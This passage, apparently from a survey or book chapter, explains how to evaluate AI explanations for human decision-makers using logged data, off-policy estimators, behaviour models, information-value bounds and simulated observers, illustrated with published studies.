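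The estimate for "always show" divides the 96 errors on explained low-confidence turns by 0.8 and the 18 errors on explained high-confidence turns by 0.25. This gives 120 + 72 = 192 errors in 1,000 turns, or 19.2 per cent, the same as before. For "never show", the estimate is 36 ÷ 0.2 + 45 ÷ 0.75 = 240 errors, or 24 per cent. With a fair coin, every weight is 2, and the method gives the same results as replay in the first example.

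Weighting works only if the log has coverage, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of making any choice the target policy might make in the same situation. In symbols, p(a | x) must be above zero wherever π(a | x) is.

Now suppose that users saw no explanation on any of the 1,000 turns. They would have made 180 errors at low confidence and 60 at high confidence. The log still gives the right answer for "never show", which is 24 per cent. For "always show", replay has no matching turns, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. The problem is harder to notice with the selective policy, because it matches the 600 high-confidence turns. Replay gives 60 ÷ 600 = 10 per cent, and the weighting formula gives 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6 per cent. Both results look good, but they leave out every turn on which the policy would have shown an explanation. The true figure is 18 per cent, and a careless analyst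 would find nothing in the log to suggest a mistake.

Coverage can also be too thin to be useful. If the system had shown explanations on only one low-confidence turn in a hundred, the log would contain about four such turns, each with a weight of 100. A single extra error among those four would raise the estimate for the whole policy by ten percentage points. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. They also often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of turns. It is better to address the problem before collecting data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows how to choose propensities that minimize the error of later estimates, even when a company does not yet know which policies it will compare.

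### How the estimates compare with live results

Li and colleagues were able to check their method against live results, which is rarely possible. Over ten days in November 2009, Yahoo recorded about 40 million visits in which it showed a story chosen at random from the roughly 20 available at the time. Meanwhile, a working algorithm chose stories for other visitors. The researchers replayed that algorithm's choices on the random log and obtained click rates very close to the live ones, for single stories and for each day overall.

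They also tested three algorithms that kept learning from clicks. The live system sometimes overrode these algorithms, for instance to force a story onto the page at a certain time, and replay could not reproduce the overrides. The gap between replayed and live click rates therefore changed from day to day, but on a given day it was nearly the same for every algorithm. Replay thus reliably showed which algorithm was better, though not its exact click rate.

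To get this agreement, Li and colleagues had to count a person's repeated views of the same story as one view. They suspected that people become less likely to click on a story the more often they see it, which would violate the assumption that visits are independent. Explanations probably have the same problem, since a user who has read "this level influenced the agent" many times may stop reading it.

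Replay has another weakness when the policy learns and the world changes quickly. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) notes that a news story stays active for a few hours to two days, and that its click rate falls throughout. Because replay discards most visits, a learning algorithm gets far fewer chances to learn about each story than it would live. An explanation system that adapts to its users would have the same disadvantage in replay.

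Spotify has applied these methods to explanations. In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018) studied its home page, where each shelf of recommendations has an explanation of why its items are there. The same album can appear on different shelves with different explanations. Their system, Bart, is a contextual bandit, a program that learns which option works best in each situation by trying alternatives and observing the response. It learns what to recommend and which explanations each user responds to.

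A bandit commonly chooses the option that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the options. With 20 options and ε = 0.1, the favourite has a propensity of 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905, and each of the others has 0.005. The log therefore has coverage, but a response to one of the other options gets a weight of 200. McInerney and colleagues collected randomised data, used weighting to estimate how their method would perform in a live test, and then ran one. Their conference abstract (RecSys, *Paper Session 1*, 2018) reports a significant improvement in user engagement in both the logged data and the live traffic.

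That result supports the method more than it supports explanations. Bart chose the music and the explanation together, so the improvement could have come mostly from better music. Its reward was also based on whether people streamed what it recommended, and McInerney and colleagues list it as an open question whether that reward approximates satisfaction. The reward doesn't measure whether listeners understood why they got a recommendation. Running a bandit also doesn't remove the need for a live comparison. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* treats a bandit as a feature that, like any other, needs its own experiment to measure its value.

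### When one response changes the next situation

A visit to a news page involves one choice, but a session with a level editor or a medical adviser involves many. Suppose a policy determines whether to show an explanation on each of ten turns, and the logged system used a fair coin toss each time. A session matches the policy only if all ten tosses agree with the policy's choices, and the probability of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A log of 1,000 sessions would contain about one match on average, and the chance that it would contain none is more than one in three. With four kinds of help instead of two options, the probability of a match falls to about one in a million.

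A changed response also changes every later turn, as it would have with the 2019 level-design agent, so treating the ten turns as separate cases does not solve the problem. If an explanation persuades a designer to keep the Goomba on turn three, the logged fourth turn still comes from a level where she had deleted it. An estimate from single turns shows only the effect of changing the explanation on one turn, in situations that arose under the old policy.

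The 18 per cent in the worked example has this limitation. It depends on the agent still having low confidence on 400 turns out of 1,000 after users begin to respond differently, and on people responding to an explanation as they did when a coin toss decided whether they saw one. Under the selective policy, users might notice that explanations appear only when the agent is unsure. They could then treat the appearance of one as a warning and stop reading the explanations. The policy might then do better or worse than estimated, and the log has no data on this.

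An analyst can avoid the need for complete matches by making the Markov assumption, which is that a short list of facts captures everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The analyst can then combine the opening of one session with the continuation of another, as long as the listed facts agree where they join. The log only needs to cover each choice in each state, not whole sequences. If the list leaves out something important, such as a user's growing distrust, the combined sessions won't resemble real ones.

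### From random assistance to live tests

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) learned policies from a log under this assumption and then tested them on new people. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. A simulated AI, which was right on three out of four questions, could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

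The log came from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with some assigned kind of help and nine test questions without any. For each block of questions, the researchers randomly matched topics such as safety or exercise goals with kinds of help, although they deliberately chose "no help" less often than the others. They summarised each situation by five facts:

- the topic of the question
- whether the AI was right
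- how well the person had done on that topic so far
- how well the person had done on three opening questions
- the person's "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking

This gives 64 possible states. Each state has four possible kinds of help, making 256 combinations, so the 3,408 assisted answers average about 13 per combination.

Buçinca and colleagues learned the policies with Q-learning, the same kind of update rule that trained the driving agent in *D'BEAST*, but here the actions were kinds of help. They optimized one policy for immediate accuracy, based only on whether people got the current question right, so in each state it effectively chose the help that had worked best there. They optimized another for learning, meaning how well people did on later test questions on the same topic without help.

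The accuracy policy worked on new people. In the first live experiment, with 316 participants, those who used it made better decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the second experiment, with 964 participants, the policy also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen help. Some groups did better with the AI than the AI would have done alone. In the first experiment, for example, people with high need for cognition got 75 per cent of the questions right, compared with 71.4 per cent for the AI.

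The learning policy mostly did not increase learning. In the first experiment, people with low need for cognition did better on the later test under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but no better than with the standard recommendation and explanation. People with high need for cognition learned about the same amount under every policy. In the second experiment, which compared six policies, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant overall differences in learning. They suggest that participants had too little chance to learn, because the researchers had cut the number of assisted questions from 21 to 15. The original log also provided little information about learning, because it had only one test question per topic after each block of help.

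The policy that improved accuracy used whether the AI was right as an input, which is not available to a real system when it gives advice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Much of what the policy did was withhold help when the AI was wrong. Their experiments show that a pattern found in a randomised log can hold for new people doing the same task, but a system that had to estimate when it was wrong would probably improve accuracy less.

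The researchers assigned the help button at random, but people decided for themselves whether to press it. Those with low need for cognition opened the help 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others. The log can therefore show the effect of offering an explanation, but comparing people who read it with those who didn't would mix the effect of reading it with existing differences between the two groups, which random display was meant to prevent.

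The conclusion also depends on which outcome the log records. In the second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also went along with the AI's mistakes more often. Explanations alone would therefore look better in a log that recorded only test scores and worse in one that recorded only reliance.

### Behaviour models

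Replay and weighting can evaluate only explanations that people saw, so they cannot evaluate a newly written one, even if the log contains thousands of similar ones. To evaluate new explanations, researchers fit a behaviour model, which predicts a person's decision from the situation, the AI's advice and the explanation. The coverage condition still applies, but it is harder to notice when it isn't met. Replay gives no answer when no turns match, whereas a behaviour model always produces a prediction, however little evidence supports it.

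Where the log has some coverage, researchers can combine the two approaches by using logged responses to correct the model. In the worked example, suppose a behaviour model predicts errors on 35 per cent of explained low-confidence turns, when the true rate is 30 per cent. If all 400 low-confidence turns had explanations, it would predict 140 errors. On the 200 turns where users saw an explanation, it predicts 70 errors, but the log contains only 60. Because those turns had a propensity of one half, researchers double the difference of 10 and subtract 20 errors from the prediction, which brings the estimate to 120 errors, or 30 per cent. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. The method cannot help when users never saw an explanation, because the log then has no responses to explanations with which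 to correct the model.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used logs from a language-model health coach to study when it should use tools such as web search and whether it should answer briefly or in detail. Seven students had rated 280 of the coach's replies, and the researchers applied a doubly robust estimate to these logs. Because the probabilities of the coach's choices (the propensities) were not known, the researchers had to estimate them from the log.

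On Ozolcer and Bae's combined measure, always using a tool scored 0.304 and never using one scored 0.044, but the interval around the higher score ran from 0.001 to 0.524. The ranking also depended on how they combined the measure's two main parts, objective results and user satisfaction. Never using a tool scored slightly higher on each part, and the combined measure favoured tools only after they weighted the parts according to each user's health literacy. Tools also seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, which the average concealed, and this is a good reason to report results by group. However, they divided seven people into four groups, so this finding may reflect one or two individuals. They make no claim about the long-run value of any policy.

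The health coach study still concerns choices that the log contained, but Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, tested how well a behaviour model predicts responses to agents that the people in its training data had never met. In their phone game, a bot sends the player one real review of a hotel, and the player decides whether to go. The player scores a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. Each bot has its own strategy, such as always sending the most positive review, or sending the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The researchers trained their models on 210 people who had played against six bots, then predicted the choices of 35 other people playing against six different bots. The two groups made 87,204 decisions in total.

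The best-performing type of model predicted 82.6 per cent of the choices correctly. Shapira and colleagues then added artificial players to the training data, and accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent. These players followed simple rules, such as trusting a bot whose recent reviews had matched the hotels' quality, and became better at the game over time. Accuracy rose more on hard cases, where versions of the same model trained from different random starting points disagreed, going from 53.7 to 60.8 per cent. Training on artificial players alone gave an overall accuracy of 78.6 per cent, lower than training on real ones.

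The overall figure is encouraging, but many of the choices were easy to predict. If a review is glowing, most people will go to the hotel no matter which bot sent the review. Evaluating an explanation depends on predicting the close choices, because those are the ones it might change. The models trained on real players predicted these little better than chance. Shapira and colleagues also studied only players who had beaten all six bots, so the results may not apply to people who gave up.

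*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a behaviour model can tell a helpful explanation from an unhelpful one. Visitors to a research website judged whether short texts were written by a person or an AI. With each text, they saw a language model's hints about what to look for. Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts. The hints hardly helped, and people were right only 51.3 per cent of the time.

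Each text had two sets of hints, shown to different people, so the researchers could compare responses to different explanations of the same text. Their behaviour model picked the set that had led to more correct answers 64.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the two sets differed by at least 25 percentage points in accuracy, it picked the better one 72.4 per cent of the time. It was less good at predicting how much the hints changed people's answers. Its predictions were off by 21 points on average, compared with 25 for always predicting no change. Part of that error is noise in the data, because only about four people judged each combination of text and hints.

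Shu and colleagues then used the behaviour model to train a language model to write better hints, rewarding it when the predicted chance of a correct human answer was high. This training makes the hints less like those in the log, so the behaviour model could easily have rewarded hints that raised its predictions without helping people. The researchers therefore tested the new hints in a randomised live experiment. People who saw them were right 63.8 per cent of the time, at least 8 percentage points more often than with any alternative tested. The live experiment was needed to show that even a rather weak predictor of human decisions was good enough to improve the explanations.

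### Predicting a response does not make an explanation true

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) used behaviour models to alter explanations so that people would make better decisions. The four tasks were judging whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether a text is toxic. In each task, an AI made a recommendation and scored how much each feature or word had contributed to it.

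They began by collecting decisions from 272 people. Some saw explanations from LIME or from SHAP, another popular method for scoring features. Others saw versions in which the researchers had randomly hidden or exaggerated some of the scores, so the log included some explanations that neither method would normally produce. In cross-validation, which tests models on data held out from training, the behaviour models correctly predicted between 65 and 79 per cent of people's decisions. It is hard to know how good that is, because if people follow the AI's recommendation three times out of four, a model that always predicts agreement will be right 75 per cent of the time.

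Li and Yin produced each altered explanation by starting from random scores and adjusting them until the behaviour model predicted the decision they wanted. They got that decision from a statistical method that combines the AI's recommendation with an independent human judgement. The combination is usually more accurate than either alone. The only other requirement was that the sum of the scores still point towards the AI's recommendation.

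| Task | Behaviour model's accuracy | Effect of altered explanations on live accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.74 | Significant improvement |
| Reoffending | 0.79 | Significant improvement |
| Biased text | 0.65 | Significant improvement |
| Toxic text | 0.76 | No significant difference |

The comparison groups saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations. Li and Yin think the toxicity task left little room for improvement, because people already got more than 80 per cent right. The behaviour model's accuracy did not predict the result well, since the least accurate model led to an improvement and the second most accurate did not. Li and Yin seem to have recruited the comparison groups first and the people who saw the altered explanations later. They adjusted for differences such as age, education and trust in AI, but randomly assigning people to all the groups at once would have given stronger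 evidence.

The altered explanations improved decisions without describing how the AI had reached its recommendation. Li and Yin made them without using the AI's internal workings, starting from random scores. A high score for "education" reflects the response that the behaviour model predicts to that score, and the AI may have ignored education altogether. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a similar system, which highlights sensible words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Those highlights could also help people make decisions without describing how the system reached its answer.

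People did not notice anything odd and rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or understandable than the ordinary ones, so asking them would not have exposed the problem. The same technique can also lead people to make worse decisions.

A randomised log can therefore show that an explanation reduces errors, and a behaviour model can help find one that does. Neither can show whether the explanation describes the agent accurately, because an invented explanation could have the same effect on people. Checking accuracy requires a test on the agent itself, like the removal tests in *D'BEAST*.

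## How much an explanation could add to recorded human decisions

Logs from users who saw no explanations, like those from Morai Maker, can still show how much the users' decisions could have improved. An explanation would probably achieve little if the decisions already reflected everything it could tell users, but it might help if they left useful information unused.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman showed how to measure this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026). They calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do using people's recorded decisions, and how much better it could do if it also had the explanation. The difference is a possible benefit, and people may gain more or less in practice.

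### The decision task and its best possible score

A decision task consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a score for each action in each state, and how often each state occurs with each piece of information. In the level editor, the state could be whether an addition is good or bad, and the actions are keeping and deleting it. A right choice scores 1 and a wrong choice scores 0. Anything that might inform the choice is a signal, including the level, the explanation and the user's own decision.

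The best achievable expected score with a signal V is:

R(V) = E over v [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

Here u(a, s) is the score for action a in state s. For each value v of the signal, the ideal reasoner works out how likely each state is and takes the action with the highest expected score. R(V) is the average of those expected scores. Without a signal, the reasoner takes the same action every time, which gives the baseline R(∅). The difference, R(V) − R(∅), is the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also defines the value of information by the best possible use of a signal, and treats the weight people actually give to AI advice separately.

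Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values for explanations. X is everything on record about a case, Z is the explanation, and H is the decision a person made without the explanation.

- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain from the case. The part that the explanation carries by itself is R(Z) − R(∅). Researchers can calculate both without any people, as long as they know the right answers.
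- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H), the part that people's decisions do not already contain. The explanation's own share is R(H, Z) − R(H). This requires decisions recorded without explanations.
- The behavioural value is the explanation's average effect on people's actual scores. This requires an experiment or a randomised log.

Suppose users judge 100 additions, 50 good and 50 bad. They keep 40 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, so they are right 70 per cent of the time. An explanation then flags 15 of the bad additions they kept and 5 of the good ones.

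| User's decision | Flag | Good | Bad | Best action | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | No | 35 | 5 | Keep | 35 |
| Keep | Yes | 5 | 15 | Delete | 15 |
| Delete | No | 10 | 30 | Delete | 30 |

An ideal reasoner who knows both the decision and the flag gets 80 per cent right, so the flag adds 10 points.

Now suppose the flag appears only on additions that users already delete, marking 20 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones. Deleting is still the best action for the 10 bad and 5 good deleted additions without a flag, so the score stays at 70 per cent. Someone using only this flag would get 65 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent using only the flag in the table. This flag is more informative on its own, but it adds nothing to users' decisions because it doesn't change any of them. It would help only if most of the deleted additions with the flag, or most of those without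 it, were good, because restoring that group would then be the better action.

Reaching 80 per cent also requires users to delete every kept addition that has a flag, although one in four of these is good. If they deleted only half of them, chosen at random, they would average 75 per cent. The flag would be worthless if the scoring treated deleting a good addition as more than three times as bad as keeping a bad one, because the ideal reasoner would then keep everything.

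R(H) can be higher than the users' own score. If users were right only 30 per cent of the time, the ideal reasoner would reverse every decision and get 70 per cent. A person's gain can exceed the human-complementary value because some of it may come from correcting mistakes that the ideal reasoner has already corrected in R(H).

The Morai Maker logs contain no independent judgement of which additions were good. A researcher could count an addition as good if it stayed in the finished level, but this would judge the designers' earlier choices by their later ones, and the only errors would be the 88 reversals that Khadivpour and Guzdial studied.

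### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from most explanations

Many methods compute an explanation from just the input and the AI's prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that such an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Here Ŷ is the prediction. The reasoner could run the explanation method itself, so it learns nothing new from seeing the output. The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about signals that are processed or noisy versions of other signals. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) explains that anyone with the original data could add the noise themselves, and so could use any strategy available to someone with only the noisy version.

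By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has the input gains nothing from the prediction if the AI used only that input. Such a reasoner has no use for an AI, so it is a poor model of human readers, who benefit from having work done for them. For example, it helps a person deciding whether 8,633 is prime to learn that it equals 89 × 97, although that fact follows from the number itself. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) makes the same point about data in general, that processing cannot add information about what one wants to predict but can make a calculation manageable.

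The ideal reasoner also knows exactly how every signal relates to the truth, which people don't. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives an example of a reasoner who lacks this knowledge. The reasoner has to predict an outcome that depends on how far a count is above or below its long-run average, but doesn't know the average. Subtracting the true average from the count helps, even though it is only a calculation on the data, because whoever chose the calculation knew the average. Similarly, an explanation from a model trained on thousands of reviews can pass on knowledge that a reader lacks.

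These explanations can therefore improve people's decisions only by making up for some human limitation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe people who take in only an imprecise version of the input, and others who judge the odds correctly but choose badly. An explanation may make it easier for the first group to work out the right odds. It may let the second group check whether the AI's reasons fit what they know, and follow the AI more when its reasons fit. People who know nothing about the task or the AI's record cannot make this check, so the explanation would have to show them how likely the AI is to be right.

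In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed existing judgements from 5,524 people who had watched videos and decided whether they were deepfakes. People's own decisions contained about 15 per cent of the available information, and the AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30 per cent, so they left much of the information unused. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to the human decisions than to the AI's, which suggests that an explanation could usefully point out flicker. The analysis required no new participants, but it cannot show whether people would act on such an explanation.

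### Two earlier experiments

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their method to two published experiments. Explanations had raised accuracy in only one of them.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones made up by paid writers. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Without help, they were right 51.1 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who saw the answers of a simple classifier, which was right on 87 per cent of the reviews, were right 61.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.7 per cent when participants also saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. It rose to 72.5 per cent when, instead of those reviews, they saw shading on the ten words with the most weight in the classifier.

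Bansal and colleagues asked people whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI would be right on 84 per cent, about as often as people working alone. Around 100 people took part in each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw highlighted phrases that supported the AI's answer, both possible answers, or one or both depending on the AI's confidence. In another version, one of the researchers picked the phrases. For beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights supporting that answer.

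The reanalysis gives these behavioural values, as changes in the proportion of correct answers:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Shaded words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake reviews | Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake reviews | Randomly shaded words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlight | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.02 at the widest |
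| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlight | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.01 at the widest |

How much an explanation could add to the recorded decisions also differed between tasks. In the fake-review task, people's decisions without explanations scored only about 0.1 above guessing, roughly a fifth of what the ideal reasoner could gain from the full text. The examples and shaded words by themselves contained between 26 and 39 per cent of the missing value. In the sentiment task, adding the explanation to people's decisions barely changed the ideal score, except when highlights supported the AI's answer on book reviews.

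The effect of random shading is hard to fit into this account. Randomly chosen words carry no information about whether a review is fake, yet shading them raised accuracy by seven points. Lai and Tan found that any shading made people follow the classifier more often. They followed it on 73.4 per cent of reviews with random shading and 78.7 per cent with real shading. Someone who followed the classifier on a random 78.7 per cent of reviews and contradicted it on the rest would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2 per cent of the time. People who saw the real shading were right 72.5 per cent of the time, so most of their success could have come from following an accurate classifier more often, without knowing when it was wrong. Following the AI more often could not have helped much in the sentiment task, where it was no better than the people it advised.

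The random shading result is consistent with the total human-complementary value, because the text and the classifier's answer contained plenty of information that people had not used. But the shading's own share of that value is zero, so a researcher who screened explanations by their own share would have rejected one that raised accuracy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that an explanation's value in isolation can understate its potential. For example, a notice that the AI is often wrong contains no information about a doctor's patient, but may lead her to rely more on her own knowledge.

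### Rich inputs and private knowledge

Counting 100 additions with and without a flag is easy, but the same calculation is misleading for text. If every review is different and has one right answer, a reasoner who learned the frequencies from those reviews would get every answer right, even if a serial number replaced each text. This overfitting makes the best possible score look much too high.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman deal with it by coarsening, which means grouping similar inputs and treating each group as one signal. They try between 10 and 100 groups, learn the frequencies from part of the data and test them on the rest. They accept a grouping only if its scores on the two parts are within about one percentage point of each other, and they keep the accepted grouping with the best overall score.

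This check is weak when there are only 50 reviews. If ten of them are held out for testing, each counts for ten percentage points, so the test can hardly detect a one-point gap. Having 100 people judge the same reviews adds data about people but not about reviews. If judgements of one review end up on both sides of the split, the test cannot detect memorising. The fake-review results may also show some overfitting. If 0.1 is a fifth of the total value, the total is 0.5, which would mean that the ideal reasoner labelled almost every review correctly. The figures are rounded, but the classifier labelled only 87 per cent correctly.

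Coarsening can also make the best score too low. A group of broadly positive beer reviews might include one that turns negative in its last sentence. A person reading that review can notice the change, which is hidden from a reasoner who knows only the group, so people could exceed the calculated score. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore recommend giving people the same coarsened inputs in any later user study. Participants in both earlier experiments had read the full reviews. Grouping the explanations can also discard a highlighted word that would have changed a reader's mind, so a complementary value near zero does not prove that the original explanation had nothing to add.

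People may also know things that are missing from the record. A doctor can see how a patient walks into the room, and a designer knows what the unfinished half of a level is for. Guo, Ustun and Hullman test for such private information by comparing R(X, H) with R(X). If adding people's decisions to the full record improves the ideal score, the decisions must reflect information outside the record, and R(X, H) becomes the right upper limit. Using blood tests as the ground truth, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' chest X-ray reports contained information that the AI models' predictions lacked, and vice versa.

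But a decision reveals only a little of what a person knows. If a designer keeps a Goomba, the log records only "keep", whether she had a plan for it or didn't notice it. An explanation might lead her to use knowledge that hadn't affected her decision, and neither R(H) nor R(X, H) would include that benefit.

### Could the method have predicted the result?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman write that their method, applied before the sentiment study, would have predicted that the explanations would be ineffective. A small pilot could have provided the decisions made without explanations, and everything else the method needs was available in advance. But they made the calculation after the result was known and had not set a threshold for how little value is too little. Their argument also relies on the explanation's own share of the value, which would have given the wrong forecast for random shading.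 Nor could the method have predicted that highlights for both answers would make people slightly less accurate on beer reviews, because extra information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected score.

A simpler forecast based only on accuracy would have worked just as well in these two cases. People judging beer reviews were already right 89 per cent of the time, so they had little room to improve. People looking for fake reviews had more room, since they were right 62 per cent of the time and their AI was right 87 per cent of the time. The method is worth the extra calculation only if it predicts better than this simpler forecast.

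Guo and colleagues tested a closely related measure on new people, with a preregistered analysis plan. They asked 421 participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent, but one also used two features that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not make sense of them. Its predictions could therefore add more to human estimates. An ideal reasoner would have used them to reduce the error by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 2.00 for the other model's predictions.

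People's errors fell by 6.24 points with the more complementary model and by 5.96 with the other. The more complementary model reduced errors more, as predicted, but the difference was small and the intervals overlapped. Both reductions were larger than the ideal reasoner's, probably because people's raw estimates contained errors that the ideal reasoner had already corrected.

The researchers also tested a new kind of explanation that highlights the features that gave the prediction its extra value. They identified these features using estimates that earlier participants had made without an AI. With the more complementary model, these highlights and ordinary SHAP scores together reduced errors by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for SHAP scores alone and 5.96 for no explanation. This result is better evidence for the approach than the reanalysis, because the researchers used recorded decisions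 to design an explanation that then helped new people. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea to text by training language models to point out useful information that decision-makers have missed.

The new highlights may also account for the ranking of the two models. With the less complementary model, people who saw the highlights reduced their errors by only 5.31 points. That model's average across all three groups was 5.96, so the other two groups must have averaged about 6.3, assuming groups of similar size. The same two groups averaged about 5.9 with the more complementary model. Without the new highlights, the less complementary model seems to have helped people slightly more, even though Guo and colleagues had designed the experiment to make the extra information matter.

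## Models that stand in for the human observer

A stand-in observer is a model that takes a person's place in the test. Like a person, it has to learn from examples how an explanation relates to the truth, whereas the ideal reasoner in Guo, Ustun and Hullman's method has this information from the start. If the observer predicts the agent better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that at least one kind of learner can use. Researchers have to give people the same questions to find out whether people can use it too.

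### Training an observer for each explanation

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this test called SimEvals. The researcher first chooses a dataset, a type of agent and a question with a known right answer. For example, the dataset might describe American adults, the agent might predict which of them earn more than $50,000 a year, and the question might be what the agent will predict for a given person.

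The researcher then generates training data for the observer. Each example contains what a participant in a user study would see, such as a person's details and an explanation of the agent's prediction, together with the right answer. The researcher trains a separate observer for each kind of explanation, and one with no explanation. Training resembles the practice round of a user study, in which participants find out whether they were right. The researcher doesn't specify how to read an explanation, so the observer has to learn a rule that works. Finally, the researcher compares the observers' accuracy on new cases.

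The observer can also be asked questions other than what the agent will predict. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked it whether the agent's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. They trained a new agent for each case because an observer that saw only one agent could have memorised where that agent's output rises and falls, and not needed the explanations.

A third test asked whether the agent's training data contained an error. In the faulty datasets, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38. A single explanation gives little evidence of such an error, so the observer saw a set of cases at once. With SHAP scores, it was right 63.2 per cent of the time when the set contained one case, 84 per cent with ten and 100 per cent with 1,000. The researchers used this result to design their study with people, who saw 1,000 explanations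 summarised in scatter plots.

### Observers and people on the same questions

For the first test, Chen and colleagues took their human results from Hase and Bansal's study of 32 students. For each of the other two tests, they recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. The workers answered 15 questions with feedback after every five, then 15 more without feedback.

The table gives the observers' accuracy in the largest setting of each test. Anchors are rules that list which features are enough to determine a prediction. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so those contributions can serve as its explanation.

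| Question | Explanation | Trained observer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the agent predict? | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Will the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Is there an error in the data? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
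| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The model observers and the people had the same clear winners. LIME came first on the first two questions, and SHAP and GAM came well ahead of LIME on the third. Random rankings would match the human winners on all three questions only once in 72 tries, so the agreement is probably not luck, though three questions are few. LIME was by far the best explanation for one task and close to useless for another, so a general score for LIME would mislead anyone choosing an explanation for a particular task.

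People's accuracy did not match the model observer's. With LIME, the observer answered 99.7 per cent of the questions about rising output correctly, while people answered 69.4 per cent correctly. The observer had reached 92.9 per cent after four training examples, whereas people had 15. Chen and colleagues found that people's scores varied more with LIME than with the other explanations, and they believe that many participants, but not all, worked out how to use it. If those who worked it out were always right and the rest guessed, about two in five would have worked it out.

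Small differences in the observer's results did not appear in people's results either. On the same question, the observer did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People did best with no explanation and worst with SHAP. With 20 people in each group, the differences among these three conditions were not statistically significant, so they don't prove that SHAP did any harm. But people who saw SHAP scores were right less often than if they had guessed, which suggests that some of them misread the scores in the same way. A positive SHAP score for a sofa's length means that its length contributed to a high predicted price. People can easily take this to mean that a longer sofa would cost more, which doesn't follow. An observer that learns only from right and wrong answers doesn't start with that assumption.

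The comparison with Hase and Bansal's students is less exact than it looks in the table. The students had to apply what they had learned from explained cases to new cases without explanations, whereas the observer received an explanation of the case it was predicting. The LIME explanation also included LIME's estimate of the agent's output, which the observer could copy. When the researchers supplied only the feature weights, the observer's accuracy fell from 100 to 96.3 per cent. Among the students, only the improvement with LIME was statistically significant.

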